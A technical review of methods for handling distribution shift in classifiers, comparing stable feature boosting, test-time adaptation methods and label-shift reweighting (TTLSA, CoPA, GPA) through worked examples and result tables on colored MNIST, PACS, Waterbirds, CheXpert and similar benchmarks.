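The simpler of the two simulations is colored MNIST without the images. The label is a fair coin flip, and the stable feature agrees with it 75% of the time. The unstable feature agrees with it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains and 10% at test. Over 100 runs, ordinary training scored 9.9%, and SFB's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.2%. The best possible score is 90%. The settings were chosen on a validation domain with 60% agreement. Tuning on that domain favors ignoring the unstable feature but doesn't reveal that its correlation with the label will reverse, so this is a cleaner test than colored MNIST. The result confirms that the formulas work when their assumptions hold.

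In the "cause-effect" simulation, X_S directly influences X_U, so complementarity fails, yet accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%. The explanation suggested earlier, that the network learns a different feature which is complementary, can be checked by listing every case. XOR is an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The printed equations are

X_S = a fair coin flip,

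Y = X_S XOR N1, where N1 is 1 with probability 0.75,

X_U = (Y XOR N2) XOR X_S, where N2 is 1 with probability β.

The value of β is 0.95 and 0.8 in the training domains and 0.1 in the test domain. In the test domain, the four combinations of features occur as follows.

| X_S | X_U | Share of cases | Share of these with label 1 | X_U XOR X_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 35% | 96% | 1 |
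| 1 | 0 | 15% | 75% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 4% | 0 |

X_U alone predicts the label no better than chance. Half the cases with X_U = 1 come from the second row and half from the fourth, so 50% of them have label 1, and the same is true of cases with X_U = 0. This holds for every β, so X_U is not an unstable feature by the paper's definition.

The last column, V, is the one that matters. Among cases with V = 1, 90% have label 1, and among cases with V = 0, 10% do. In the training domains this relationship reverses because β is high there, so V is unstable. V is also complementary to X_S. Among cases with label 1, V is 1 in 90% of cases whether X_S is 0 or 1. In contrast, X_U is 1 in 90% of the label-1 cases when X_S is 0 and in 10% when X_S is 1. At least for the raw features, then, complementarity is strongly violated in the test domain, contrary to the paper's suggestion that the violation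 is weak.

Given V, Algorithm 1 works as it does in colored MNIST. The pseudo-labels average 0.60 among cases with V = 1, and the correction raises this to 0.90, the true value.

The network receives both X_S and X_U, so it can compute V, and its test-domain accuracy of 11.6% after ordinary training shows that it does. The lowest accuracy any rule can have there is 10%, and only the rule that uses V as in training has it. A rule that used only X_S would have an accuracy of 75% or 25%, and one that used only X_U would have 50%.

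SFB's training objective also favors V, because the joint predictor adds a term for Φ_U to the stable log-odds. V can improve this sum, but raw X_U can't because its effect on the label reverses with X_S.

All this is inferred from the equations, since Eastwood, Singh and colleagues don't report what their trained networks compute. A simple check would be restricting Φ_U's input to X_U, which should keep accuracy near 75%. A harder test of robustness would use a copy of a stable cue, like the "feverish" note in the hospital example. No function of the copy and the stable cues could then be both informative and complementary, so the network could not avoid the violation.

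### PACS

On PACS, the researchers trained on three image styles and tested on the fourth. They chose settings by holding out each training style in turn, without using target labels, which makes the PACS test fairer than the colored MNIST one. They averaged results over five runs.

| Test style | Ordinary training | IRM | ACTIR | SFB before adaptation | SFB after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
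| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| Average | 78.0% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

Accuracy was 2.1 to 2.9 points higher after adaptation in all four styles. The gains on photographs and cartoons are several times the standard errors, and the gain on art is about twice the standard errors. The gain on sketches is no larger than the standard errors, so it could be chance. SFB's largest lead over ordinary training, 6.4 points on sketches, came mostly from the stable predictor, which was already 4.3 points ahead before adaptation.

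The figures for ordinary training are lower than other groups report. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), which uses the same type of network and default settings from a common test suite, reports that ordinary training scored 73.6% on sketches, more than SFB after adaptation, and 79.8% on average. MLDG, which uses no target data, averaged 81.3%, level with SFB. The two papers select settings differently, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of protocol changed the sketch result by about 8 points, compared with about 2 from relearning. The comparison of SFB before and after adaptation is more reliable because it stays within one protocol.

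The paper reports no oracle accuracy for PACS, so we can't tell what share of the lost accuracy was recovered. It is also unclear which features the relearned classifier uses. PACS was not built with color or background as an unstable feature of known strength, and no one has checked whether the learned features are complementary.

### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 uses three of its five hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. SFB's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.3% after adaptation, and its standard error fell from 1.2 to 0.7 points. The retuned versions of ordinary training and IRM both scored 90.2%.

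Eastwood, Singh and colleagues argue that SFB should not be expected to improve accuracy here, because it can help only where enforcing stability already improves accuracy in new domains, and IRM did no better than ordinary training. They attribute this to pretraining on ImageNet and the lack of a severe shift.

Their argument is plausible but doesn't quite follow. Relearning can close the gap between the stable predictor and the oracle, and comparing IRM with ordinary training doesn't measure that gap. If color in colored MNIST agreed with the label 90% of the time at test, as it does in one of the training domains, ordinary training would beat IRM by a wide margin, but relearning could still raise the stable predictor's accuracy from 75% to 90%.

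A simpler reason may be that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan tissue. Within one hospital, the stain probably does little to predict whether an image contains a tumor, since the same laboratory treats healthy and diseased tissue. A feature like this changes between domains without predicting the label, so there is nothing to relearn. Training on labels from the fifth hospital would show whether any accuracy was left to recover.

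### Reruns by other groups

Independent reruns of SFB are rare. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, list SFB in a table of related methods but don't include it in their experiments. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, wrote their own implementation and ran it with a larger network on two more datasets. Office-Home has images of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. DomainNet has six styles, including infographics and quick line drawings. The table gives average accuracy over the styles. GMDG is a recent method that doesn't adapt to the target domain, and BAG is Li and colleagues' own method.

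| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6% | 40.9% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 33.9% |
| ACTIR | 70.6% | 38.7% |
| SFB | 69.6% | 43.5% |
| GMDG | 71.7% | 44.6% |
| BAG | 72.0% | 44.8% |

SFB beat ordinary training by 2.0 and 2.6 points, similar to its 3.2-point lead on PACS, but GMDG did better on both datasets without relearning anything. SFB's largest gain on DomainNet was on infographics, from 18.8% to 25.3%. On the line drawings, ordinary training scored only 12.2% and SFB scored 12.0%, perhaps because the stable predictor is so weak there that its pseudo-labels are nearly worthless. Li and colleagues don't report SFB's accuracy before adaptation, so part of its lead may come from the stable predictor rather than adaptation, as it did on sketches. They copied SFB's PACS results from the 2023 paper, so their table doesn't independently confirm them.

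BAG adapts much like SFB but is meant to handle label shift. It assumes that the stable feature is conditionally invariant, so the pseudo-labels' accuracies on the two classes, e0 and e1, are the same in every domain. It can then measure them on labeled training data instead of inferring them from the stable predictor's probabilities in the target domain. When it combines the predictions, it subtracts the class prior from training.

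In the earlier label-shift example, SFB badly underestimated the shares of red and green images that have label 1. BAG's formula recovers those shares exactly because the training error rates still hold. If the stable feature caused the label, as with the undercooked chicken, those error rates would no longer hold after a shift, and SFB's estimates would be correct.

BAG beats SFB by 2.4 points on Office-Home and 1.3 points on DomainNet. That lead can't be credited to this correction alone, because BAG also learns its features with a generative model and combines classifiers trained for each domain according to how much a new image resembles each domain.

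## Why does ordinary test-time adaptation not do the same?

SFB takes its pseudo-labels from a separate stable predictor. Most test-time adaptation methods have only one model, which learns from its own predictions.

### Learning from one's own guesses

In self-training, a model labels the target cases with its most likely classes, trains on these pseudo-labels, and then labels the cases again. Entropy minimization, which *SPeaR* (2026) describes as the standard objective in test-time adaptation, needs no explicit labels. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two classes and a probability p of class 1, it is

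−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.33 when p is 90%, and zero when the model is certain. The method changes the model in small steps that lower the average entropy over the target cases. Tent, the best-known version, changes only the parameters that rescale signals in a network's normalization layers.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two procedures take the same steps in a linear model if self-training relabels the cases after every step. Both push each prediction further in the direction it already leans.

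Ordinary test-time adaptation goes wrong when an unstable feature's correlation with the label has reversed. For example, a predictor fitted to both colored MNIST training domains, where color agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, gives color odds of 5.7 to 1 and shape odds of 3 to 1, so it always follows color. In the target domain, color agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Shape and color point to the same label in 30% of images, and on these the predictor is 94% confident but 25% accurate. On the other 70%, it is 65% confident and less than 4% accurate.

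Entropy minimization then reduces the predictor's use of shape. In the 70% of images where the two features conflict, shape lowers the predictor's confidence, so giving it less weight lowers the entropy. The 30% where they agree have the opposite effect, but there are too few of them to prevent this. The weight on shape even becomes negative, because reading shape in reverse makes the predictor still more confident about most images. The unlabeled data are enough to tell that shape and color usually disagree in this domain, but not which of the two has changed its meaning. SFB attributes the change to color because it uses shape as its anchor.

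Test-time adaptation methods often adapt only on confident cases, because uncertain ones produce large, noisy updates. EATA does this, and so does SAR, the method that *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) builds on. In the example, this filter would keep the images with 94% confidence, three quarters of which have the wrong pseudo-label. Shape and color agree in all of these images, so they contain no evidence against color.

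### The sweep over color agreement

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tests self-training on colored MNIST at eleven levels of agreement between color and label. The column headings in its results run from 1.0 down to 0.5 and then from −0.6 to −1.0. A minus sign means that color is reversed, so at −0.9 color agrees with the label 10% of the time. The table below converts the headings into agreement rates. "Self-trained" means that the network updated all its layers on its own pseudo-labels.

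| Color agrees with label | Ordinary training | Ordinary, self-trained | IRM | IRM, self-trained | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 60% | 61.4% | 59.9% | 69.9% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
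| 40% | 43.5% | 40.0% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 30.1% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 25.1% | 19.6% | 69.8% | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 9.9% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

(The paper's main results give 27.9% for ordinary training at 10% agreement, so the sweep presumably used networks with different settings.)

After self-training, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy almost exactly matched the rate at which color agrees with the label. Before self-training, the network still used shape a little, which gave it 7.6% accuracy when color was fully reversed. Self-training removed this use of shape, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

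The network trained with IRM does much better with the same procedure. Its first pseudo-labels are based on shape, so it can learn from them how color relates to the label in the target domain. Self-training raises its accuracy from 69.4% to 98.2% when color is fully reversed. A stable starting point is therefore enough to relearn a strongly informative feature, even without SFB's other steps.

Self-training has no way to judge how much weight to give color. At 60% agreement it lowers the IRM network's accuracy from 69.9% to 63.3%, and the reported spread between runs grows from 0.7 to 4.7 points. Over most of the table, the self-trained IRM network scores about the same as following color alone in the better direction. Color is presumably easier for a network to learn than shape, so repeated training on its own labels shifts the network toward color regardless of how well color predicts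 the label. SFB's bias correction estimates that color at 60% agreement gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, which is too weak to outweigh shape's 3 to 1, and SFB scores 70.9%.

SFB thus stays close to the better of color and shape throughout the range. It falls behind the unadapted IRM network only at 50% and 40% agreement, by 0.7 and 1.7 points. These gaps are about as large as the spread between runs, so they may be partly chance.

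Gentler forms of adaptation had little effect. Updating only the last layer changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. T3A, which replaces the last layer with an average representation of each class and assigns each new case to the class whose average is nearest, lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 7.6% to 4.5% under full reversal and raised the IRM network's from 69.4% to 73.4%.

In the simpler of the two simulations, self-training changed nothing. The ordinary network's accuracy stayed at 9.9% and the IRM network's at 74.9%, as one would expect when a model's pseudo-labels already match its predictions. On PACS, self-training changed both networks' accuracy by less than a point on photographs, art and cartoons, and lowered it by 2.3 and 2.7 points on sketches.

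### When entropy minimization does remove a misleading feature

Self-training can help if the unstable feature is useless in the target domain but not reversed. Chen and colleagues study linear classifiers in this situation. The classifier adds a score from the stable signal to a score from the spurious feature, and the sign of the total t decides the class. They replace entropy with the similar function e^(−|t|), which is also largest at t = 0.

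In the target domain, the spurious feature acts as random noise on the score. Suppose it adds or subtracts 1. If the signal is clear and gives a case a score of 3, this noise raises the average loss from 0.050 to 0.077, so training reduces the weight of the spurious feature. If the signal leaves a case undecided, with a score of 0, the noise lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases the weight.

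The clear cases outweigh the undecided ones only if the classes are well separated and the starting classifier is decently accurate without relying too much on the spurious feature. Chen and colleagues prove that the feature's weight then shrinks to nearly zero. A low average entropy at the start isn't enough, because a few undecided cases can still increase the weight if the classifier is already so confident about most of the others that they no longer influence training.

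Their experiments show that a small difference in the training data can determine whether self-training helps or hurts. In a version of colored MNIST with ten classes, color matched the class 95% of the time in training and was random in the target domain. Self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When color matched the class 97% of the time in training, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. A third test involved telling men from women in photographs of celebrities, where hair color matched gender perfectly in training but not in the target domain. Self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%.

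Even when adaptation succeeds, the theorem guarantees only that the spurious feature drops out, which leaves a stable predictor. The feature could not improve predictions in this setting, because it is uninformative in the target domain. But the theorem does not cover a feature whose correlation with the label reverses.

### Learning only from cases where shape matters

Several methods make self-training safer by adding information about which features to trust. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced one of the first, Destroy Your Object (DeYO), and explained why confidence is a poor filter. One of its test sets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. In training, the background usually matches the bird. In the group where the network did worst, the quarter of the images with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident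 predictions, had the lowest accuracy.

The paper calls a case harmful if an entropy update on it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. For a linear classifier, the test is whether

ŷ × (features of the case) · (average features in class 1 − average features in class 0)

is negative, where ŷ is the predicted class, written as +1 or −1, and the dot stands for multiplying feature by feature and adding up. In colored MNIST, write each feature as +1 if it suggests label 1 and −1 otherwise. In the target domain with 10% agreement, the difference between the class averages is 1 for shape and −1.6 for color.

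If both features indicate label 1 and the classifier predicts 1, the result is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If color indicates 1, shape indicates 0 and the classifier follows color, the result is −1 − 1.6 = −2.6. Every image is therefore harmful to a classifier that follows color, including the 10% that it labels correctly. If the classifier follows shape instead, images where the two features disagree give +2.6. These images make up 70% of the data, which helps explain why self-training worked so well when it started from the IRM network.

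DeYO selects images on which the network relies on shape. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps colors and textures, and then measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. It minimizes entropy only on images with low entropy and a large drop, and gives the most weight to those with the largest drops. The method relies on the assumption that an object's shape predicts its label everywhere.

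*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea in a method called DualTTA. It makes a second altered copy of each case by randomly changing the average and spread of the signals in an early layer of the network, which changes the style of an image but not its content. A prediction is likely correct if it changes a lot when the patches move and little when the style changes. DualTTA lowers the entropy of these predictions, which makes the network more sure of them, and raises the entropy of predictions with the opposite pattern.

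The table gives their results, and all methods use the same networks. The worst group is the combination of class and color, or of class and background, that has the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST, average | Colored MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5% | 20.1% | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| Tent | 56.5% | 9.0% | 83.6% | 55.0% |
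| SAR | 58.1% | 11.8% | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| EATA | 60.7% | 17.6% | 80.7% | 52.2% |
| DeYO | 78.0% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% |

The three methods that rely on entropy alone lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, Tent did this while raising average accuracy, so the average can hide the damage. DualTTA clearly beats DeYO on colored MNIST, but its lead is unclear in the worst group of Waterbirds, where the original DeYO paper reports 73.9%, which is higher than DualTTA's accuracy.

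Most of DualTTA's gain on colored MNIST comes from choosing the right cases. Accuracy falls to 74.6% without the patch test and to 79.2% without the style test. If DualTTA never raises entropy, accuracy is 80.7%, so raising entropy, the step meant to unlearn misleading cues, adds about 1.5 points.

Both methods aim to suppress the unstable feature, and neither estimates how it relates to the label in the target domain. DualTTA's second step can only make a prediction less certain, and it doesn't supply the opposite answer. But the first step trains on shape-based predictions with color still visible, so it may relearn some of the unstable feature by accident, as self-training did for the IRM network. If the test kept the original 25% label noise, an average of 82.1% would prove that it did, since shape alone can't exceed 75%. The network scored 63.5% before adaptation, so this test is milder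 than the sweep above at 10% agreement, and DualTTA's accuracy can't be compared directly with SFB's.

### Cutting the unstable feature out

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, suppress unstable features directly. Their method, TACT, makes many copies of each target case, changing only things that shouldn't affect the label. For online comments, it adds short sentences that mention demographic groups, because such mentions went along with toxicity in the training data. It then finds the direction in which the network's internal representation varies most across the copies. If e is this direction, with length 1, and z is the representation, TACT replaces z with

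z − (z · e) e,

which removes whatever z contains along e. It does the same to the template that the network uses for each class, and it can remove several directions at once.

On the comments, TACT raised worst-group accuracy from 55.4% to 71.8%. Tent left it at 55.4%, and SHOT, which combines pseudo-labels with an entropy objective, lowered it to 13.9%. Liu and colleagues also tested two sets of pictures of ImageNet's object classes, where they did not know what had changed and used general-purpose image alterations. TACT gained only 1.8 and 0.4 points there. They chose the settings of all methods using labels from the test data, so a real user should expect somewhat worse results.

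TACT relies on a person knowing which changes don't affect the label. In colored MNIST, one could recolor each digit, and TACT would find the color direction and remove it. The result would be at best a stable predictor with 75% accuracy, however informative color was in the target domain. One advantage over SFB is that TACT doesn't need several training domains to identify the unstable feature.

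### When predictions collapse onto a few classes

Training a model on its own predictions can also fail without any reversed feature. If the model slightly favors some classes, its pseudo-labels favor them too, and training on them strengthens the preference. The predictions may narrow to a few classes until the model is useless, which is called pseudo-label collapse. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* tracks the effective number of classes in the pseudo-labels and finds that error rises as this number falls.

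Its remedy, SCALAR, keeps a window of recent predictions, for example the last 1,024, and adjusts them so that each class receives a set share of the total probability. The shares are equal by default. The adjustment alternates between rescaling each class to its share and making each case's probabilities add up to 1 again. For example, if recent predictions average 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" and the target is half each, the first round changes a new prediction of 60% "cat" to 14%. The model then learns partly from these adjusted labels.

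SCALAR helps most when the model adapts fast. In one test on degraded photographs, 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, and the favored classes changed over time. With fast adaptation, the average error was 86.8% without SCALAR, and the model collapsed in two of three runs. With SCALAR, the average error was 48.1% and no run collapsed, even though its target of equal class shares was wrong for this data. With slow adaptation, SCALAR raised the error slightly, from 47.5% to 49.1%.

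*SPeaR* limits self-reinforcement differently, by skipping the entropy update for batches on which the model is already confident. EATA prefers confident cases, but *SPeaR* adapts a much smaller part of the model, where further updates on such cases correct little but keep changing the model. Skipping them gave a small gain on average.

SCALAR's anchor is the expected mix of classes, which gives no information about individual features, so the method neither relearns an unstable feature nor suppresses it. On colored MNIST with color fully reversed, a network that uses color as in training gets every image wrong. It still labels half of the images 1 and half 0, which exactly matches SCALAR's default target.

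## What changes when the unstable attribute is labeled in the training data?

When the correlation between color and label reverses in colored MNIST, the two classes stay equally common, so class shares alone don't reveal the change. The shares of the four combinations of class and color do change. Most training images are red with label 1 or green with label 0, while most target images are red with label 0 or green with label 1. If the color of every training image is recorded, a model can learn to recognize these combinations and estimate their new shares from unlabeled target images.

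The labeled attribute z could be a color, a background, a patient's sex or the type of scanner, and a group is a combination of a label y and a value of z. The methods below assume that the group shares Pr[y, z] change between domains but the distribution of the input within each group, Pr[x | y, z], does not. This is label shift with groups in place of classes. The methods therefore rely on the fixed distribution Pr[x | y, z] instead of a stable predictor.

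### Reweighting by group shares

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a group for a given target image is proportional to how well the image fits the group times the group's share:

Pr_target[y, z | x] ∝ Pr[x | y, z] × Pr_target[y, z].

The first factor would be hard to model directly for photographs. But the same rule holds in the training domain, so an ordinary classifier that predicts the group provides it up to a constant:

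Pr[x | y, z] ∝ Pr_train[y, z | x] / Pr_train[y, z].

Substituting this into the first line gives

Pr_target[y, z | x] ∝ Pr_train[y, z | x] × Pr_target[y, z] / Pr_train[y, z].

The probability of a label is then the sum of its joint probabilities with each value of the attribute. For example, a photograph may show a water bird (class 1) or a land bird (class 0) against water (z1) or land (z2). Bird and background match in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the target images. The table shows the calculation for one photograph.

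| Group | Share in training | Share in target | Classifier's probability | Probability × ratio of shares | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water (y1, z1) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.02 |
| Water bird on land (y1, z2) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.28 |
| Land bird on water (y0, z1) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.250 | 0.70 |
| Land bird on land (y0, z2) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.00 |

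The classifier gives water bird a probability of 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Reweighting lowers this to (0.067 + 0.900) / 3.222 = 0.30, so the prediction changes to land bird.

Dividing the classifier's probabilities by the training shares gives 1.3, 2, 5 and 0.1, so the photograph fits a land bird on water best. The classifier gave a water bird the higher probability only because land birds on water were so rare in training. In a domain where all four groups are equally common, the probability of a water bird would be 0.39.

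### Estimating the shares without labels

The training shares can be counted, but the target shares are unknown. Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Invariance*, estimate them from unlabeled target images with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for data with a missing variable. They call the method test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA):

1. Start with the training shares.
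2. For each target image, compute the probability of every group with the reweighting formula and the current shares (the E step).
3. Average these probabilities over the target images, and use the averages as the new shares (the M step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares settle, then use them to predict the labels.

In colored MNIST, color is visible, so EM only has to estimate the share of label 1 among images of each color. In the running example, 10% of red images in the target domain have label 1 and 30% have shape 1. Suppose 90% of red images had label 1 in training. Starting from the training shares, the first E step gives label 1 a probability of 0.96 for red images with shape 1 and 0.75 for other red images. The average, 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.81, becomes the new share. The next three rounds give 0.69, 0.56 and 0.45. The estimate is 0.18 after ten rounds and 0.12 after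 twenty, approaching the true 0.10.

If EM starts from equal shares instead, its first round gives 0.40 for red images, the same as the average pseudo-label that SFB gets from the stable predictor. SFB's bias correction then goes from 0.40 to 0.10 in one step, while EM gets there gradually. In this example, the two methods therefore extract the same information from the same images. EM doesn't need SFB's clipping step because its estimates always stay between 0 and 1.

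EM is slow here because shape is a weak clue. With clearer images, the first E step would give more certain estimates, so EM would need fewer rounds.

Sun and colleagues note that the likelihood of the unlabeled images is concave in the shares, so EM cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, and that the best shares are unique if the input carries some information that distinguishes the groups. More strictly, the input must distinguish every mixture of groups from every other. For example, their supplement mentions, for a different purpose, an input that is 1 if the label or the attribute is 1, and 0 otherwise. With this input, the target images only show how common the group (0, 0) is. EM splits the remaining share among the other three groups in their training proportions, whatever the true split is.

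With many groups and few images, some estimated shares may be zero by chance. The supplement therefore includes a version that adds a few imaginary images to each group before averaging.

### Training and calibrating the group classifier

A network trained on the raw data may rely on the attribute and never learn what the birds look like, and reweighting cannot fix that. TTLSA therefore uses logit adjustment during training, which makes the network fit the data as if all groups were equally common. Multiplying its predicted probabilities by each group's share of the training data then recovers the probabilities for the training domain. Without adaptation, the logit-adjusted network is also an approximately invariant predictor.

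The probabilities then need calibration. If s_m is the network's score for group m, TTLSA makes the probability proportional to

exp(s_m / T + b_m),

with one temperature T and a separate offset b_m for each group, fitted on held-out training data. The offsets matter because EM uses the probabilities of all groups. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the most likely class, from complete calibration, which concerns every class. The reweighting formula assumes complete calibration.

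Sun and colleagues tested the method without calibration on chest X-rays. All methods did worse and varied more between runs, and a large gap opened between TTLSA with estimated shares and TTLSA with the true ones. Uncalibrated probabilities therefore seem to harm the estimates of the shares more than they harm the reweighting.

### What TTLSA gained in experiments

Sun and colleagues ran experiments on colored MNIST and on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. On each, they trained in one domain where the label and attribute were strongly correlated, then tested in 21 domains where the correlation ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. For the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. They measured AUC, the probability that a random case of class 1 gets a higher score than a random case of class 0.

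Ordinary training performed steadily worse as the test domain moved away from the training domain, while the performance of the invariant predictors stayed flat. TTLSA matched the best invariant predictor where label and attribute were unrelated and beat it elsewhere, with the largest gains at the two ends of the range. The accuracy formula for colored MNIST predicts this pattern. TTLSA improved with batches of only 64 unlabeled images, and with 512 its performance came closer to that of a version given the true shares.

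The X-ray result depends on how easily a model can recognize the attribute. A simple classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.973 and fluid with only 0.861 from the same image features. Sun and colleagues also caution that some decisions must not depend on such an attribute, even if using it would improve accuracy.

Resampling the groups created the shifts in these two tests, so the assumption of a constant Pr[x | y, z] held by design. Four standard benchmarks provide a less controlled test. In CelebA, the task is to predict the hair color of celebrities, and the attribute is sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict how two sentences relate, and the attribute is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions minority groups. The table gives average accuracy. SUBG trains on the same number of examples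 from each group, and gDRO minimizes the loss of the worst group.

| Dataset | Largest group's share, training → target | Ordinary training | SUBG | gDRO | TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

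TTLSA beat ordinary training only on Waterbirds, the one dataset where the group shares changed a lot in a direction that hurt ordinary training. TTLSA had little to adapt to on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CivilComments, the largest group became even more common, which favored ordinary training, and TTLSA scored three points lower.

Adaptation can also lower accuracy on a rare group. The worst-group results that Sun and colleagues highlight come from the logit-adjusted network without adaptation, which scored 84.7% on CelebA's worst group, presumably blond men. After EM, that accuracy was 51.3%. The reweighting formula maximizes average accuracy, so it assigns an image to a rare group only when the evidence is strong. On Waterbirds, where the rare groups had become common, EM raised accuracy on the original worst group from 88.4% to 93.7%.

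TTLSA may not need attribute labels for every training example. Sun and colleagues removed up to 94% of the labels and replaced them with predictions from a model trained on the rest. Their conclusion that accuracy "barely drops" holds for average accuracy on three of the datasets. On CivilComments, however, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 79.3% to 66.6%.

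### CoPA and GPA

TTLSA needs a share for every group, which is impractical if the attribute is a patient's exact age or a combination of many properties. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, avoid this by treating the attribute as an input. Their method, CoPA, needs only the conditional prevalence Pr[y | z], such as the share of melanomas among patients of a given age. It splits the prediction in each domain e into two parts:

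Pr_e[y | x, z] ∝ g_e(z) × f(x, z).

Here g_e(z) is the conditional prevalence in domain e, and f(x, z) is a network that all domains share. Under the same assumption as before, f is proportional to Pr[x | y, z], so it measures how well the input fits each label given the attribute. Nguyen and colleagues describe the ratio Pr[y | x, z] / Pr[y | z] as invariant, but it is invariant only up to a factor that is the same for every label. This factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

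Suppose the background in the bird example is known to be water. The classifier's probability of a water bird is then 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71, and the training prevalence of water birds on water is 0.9. Dividing out this prevalence leaves the odds that f contributes, 3.75 to 1 for a land bird. With the target prevalence of 0.1, the probability of a water bird is 0.03. TTLSA gave 0.30 because it allowed for a land background. Seeing the attribute can therefore make the prediction much more certain.

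CoPA first estimates g_e in each training domain by counting, or with a small network if the attribute is continuous. It then trains f with each g_e held fixed. In the target domain it estimates a new g from pairs of labels and attributes, which don't have to come with images. A hospital might have such pairs in its records even if nobody has linked them to its scans. (The 2023 algorithm, as printed, omits the rescaling step during training. The loss would then be −log g − log f, and g would have no effect on what f learns. Presumably the code does rescale.)

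Generalized Prevalence Adjustment (GPA), the 2024 successor, no longer needs target labels. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the new g from unlabeled inputs with known attributes, using at most five rounds of EM. Each round uses the current g and the fixed f to compute label probabilities for the target cases, then fits g to predict those probabilities from the attribute alone. In the red-image example, five rounds starting from equal shares would bring the estimate to 0.21, which is low enough for color to determine the answers but still far from 0.10.

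For cases without a recorded attribute, GPA uses input knockout. During training it randomly replaces z with a placeholder outside the normal range, so that f and g also learn what to output when z is missing. For the placeholder, g outputs the overall share of each class.

If z is missing for the whole target domain, GPA can correct only for plain label shift. In the bird example, each class makes up half of the images in both training and the target domain, so GPA would have nothing to adjust and would leave the water bird at 0.70. TTLSA infers the background from the photograph and would reach 0.30.

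### The experiments with CoPA and GPA

Nguyen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of positives detected with the share of positive predictions that are correct. They give the results only as bar charts, averaged over five runs. GPA scored higher than ordinary training and the invariant methods on colored MNIST and chest X-rays, and matched or beat them on skin images. Nguyen and colleagues did not run TTLSA, so the experiments don't show whether modeling Pr[y | z] is more accurate than modeling the group shares.

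The paper's version of colored MNIST differs a lot from the usual one. By its equations, class 1 makes up 48% and 41% of the images in the two training domains but only about 3% in the test domain. The correlation between color and label weakens but does not reverse. A network that saw only grayscale images also did worse than CoPA, because ignoring color does not correct for the change in class shares. The experiment is therefore more a test of label shift than of relearning a reversed feature. This may also be why GPA lost only one to two points without the colors.

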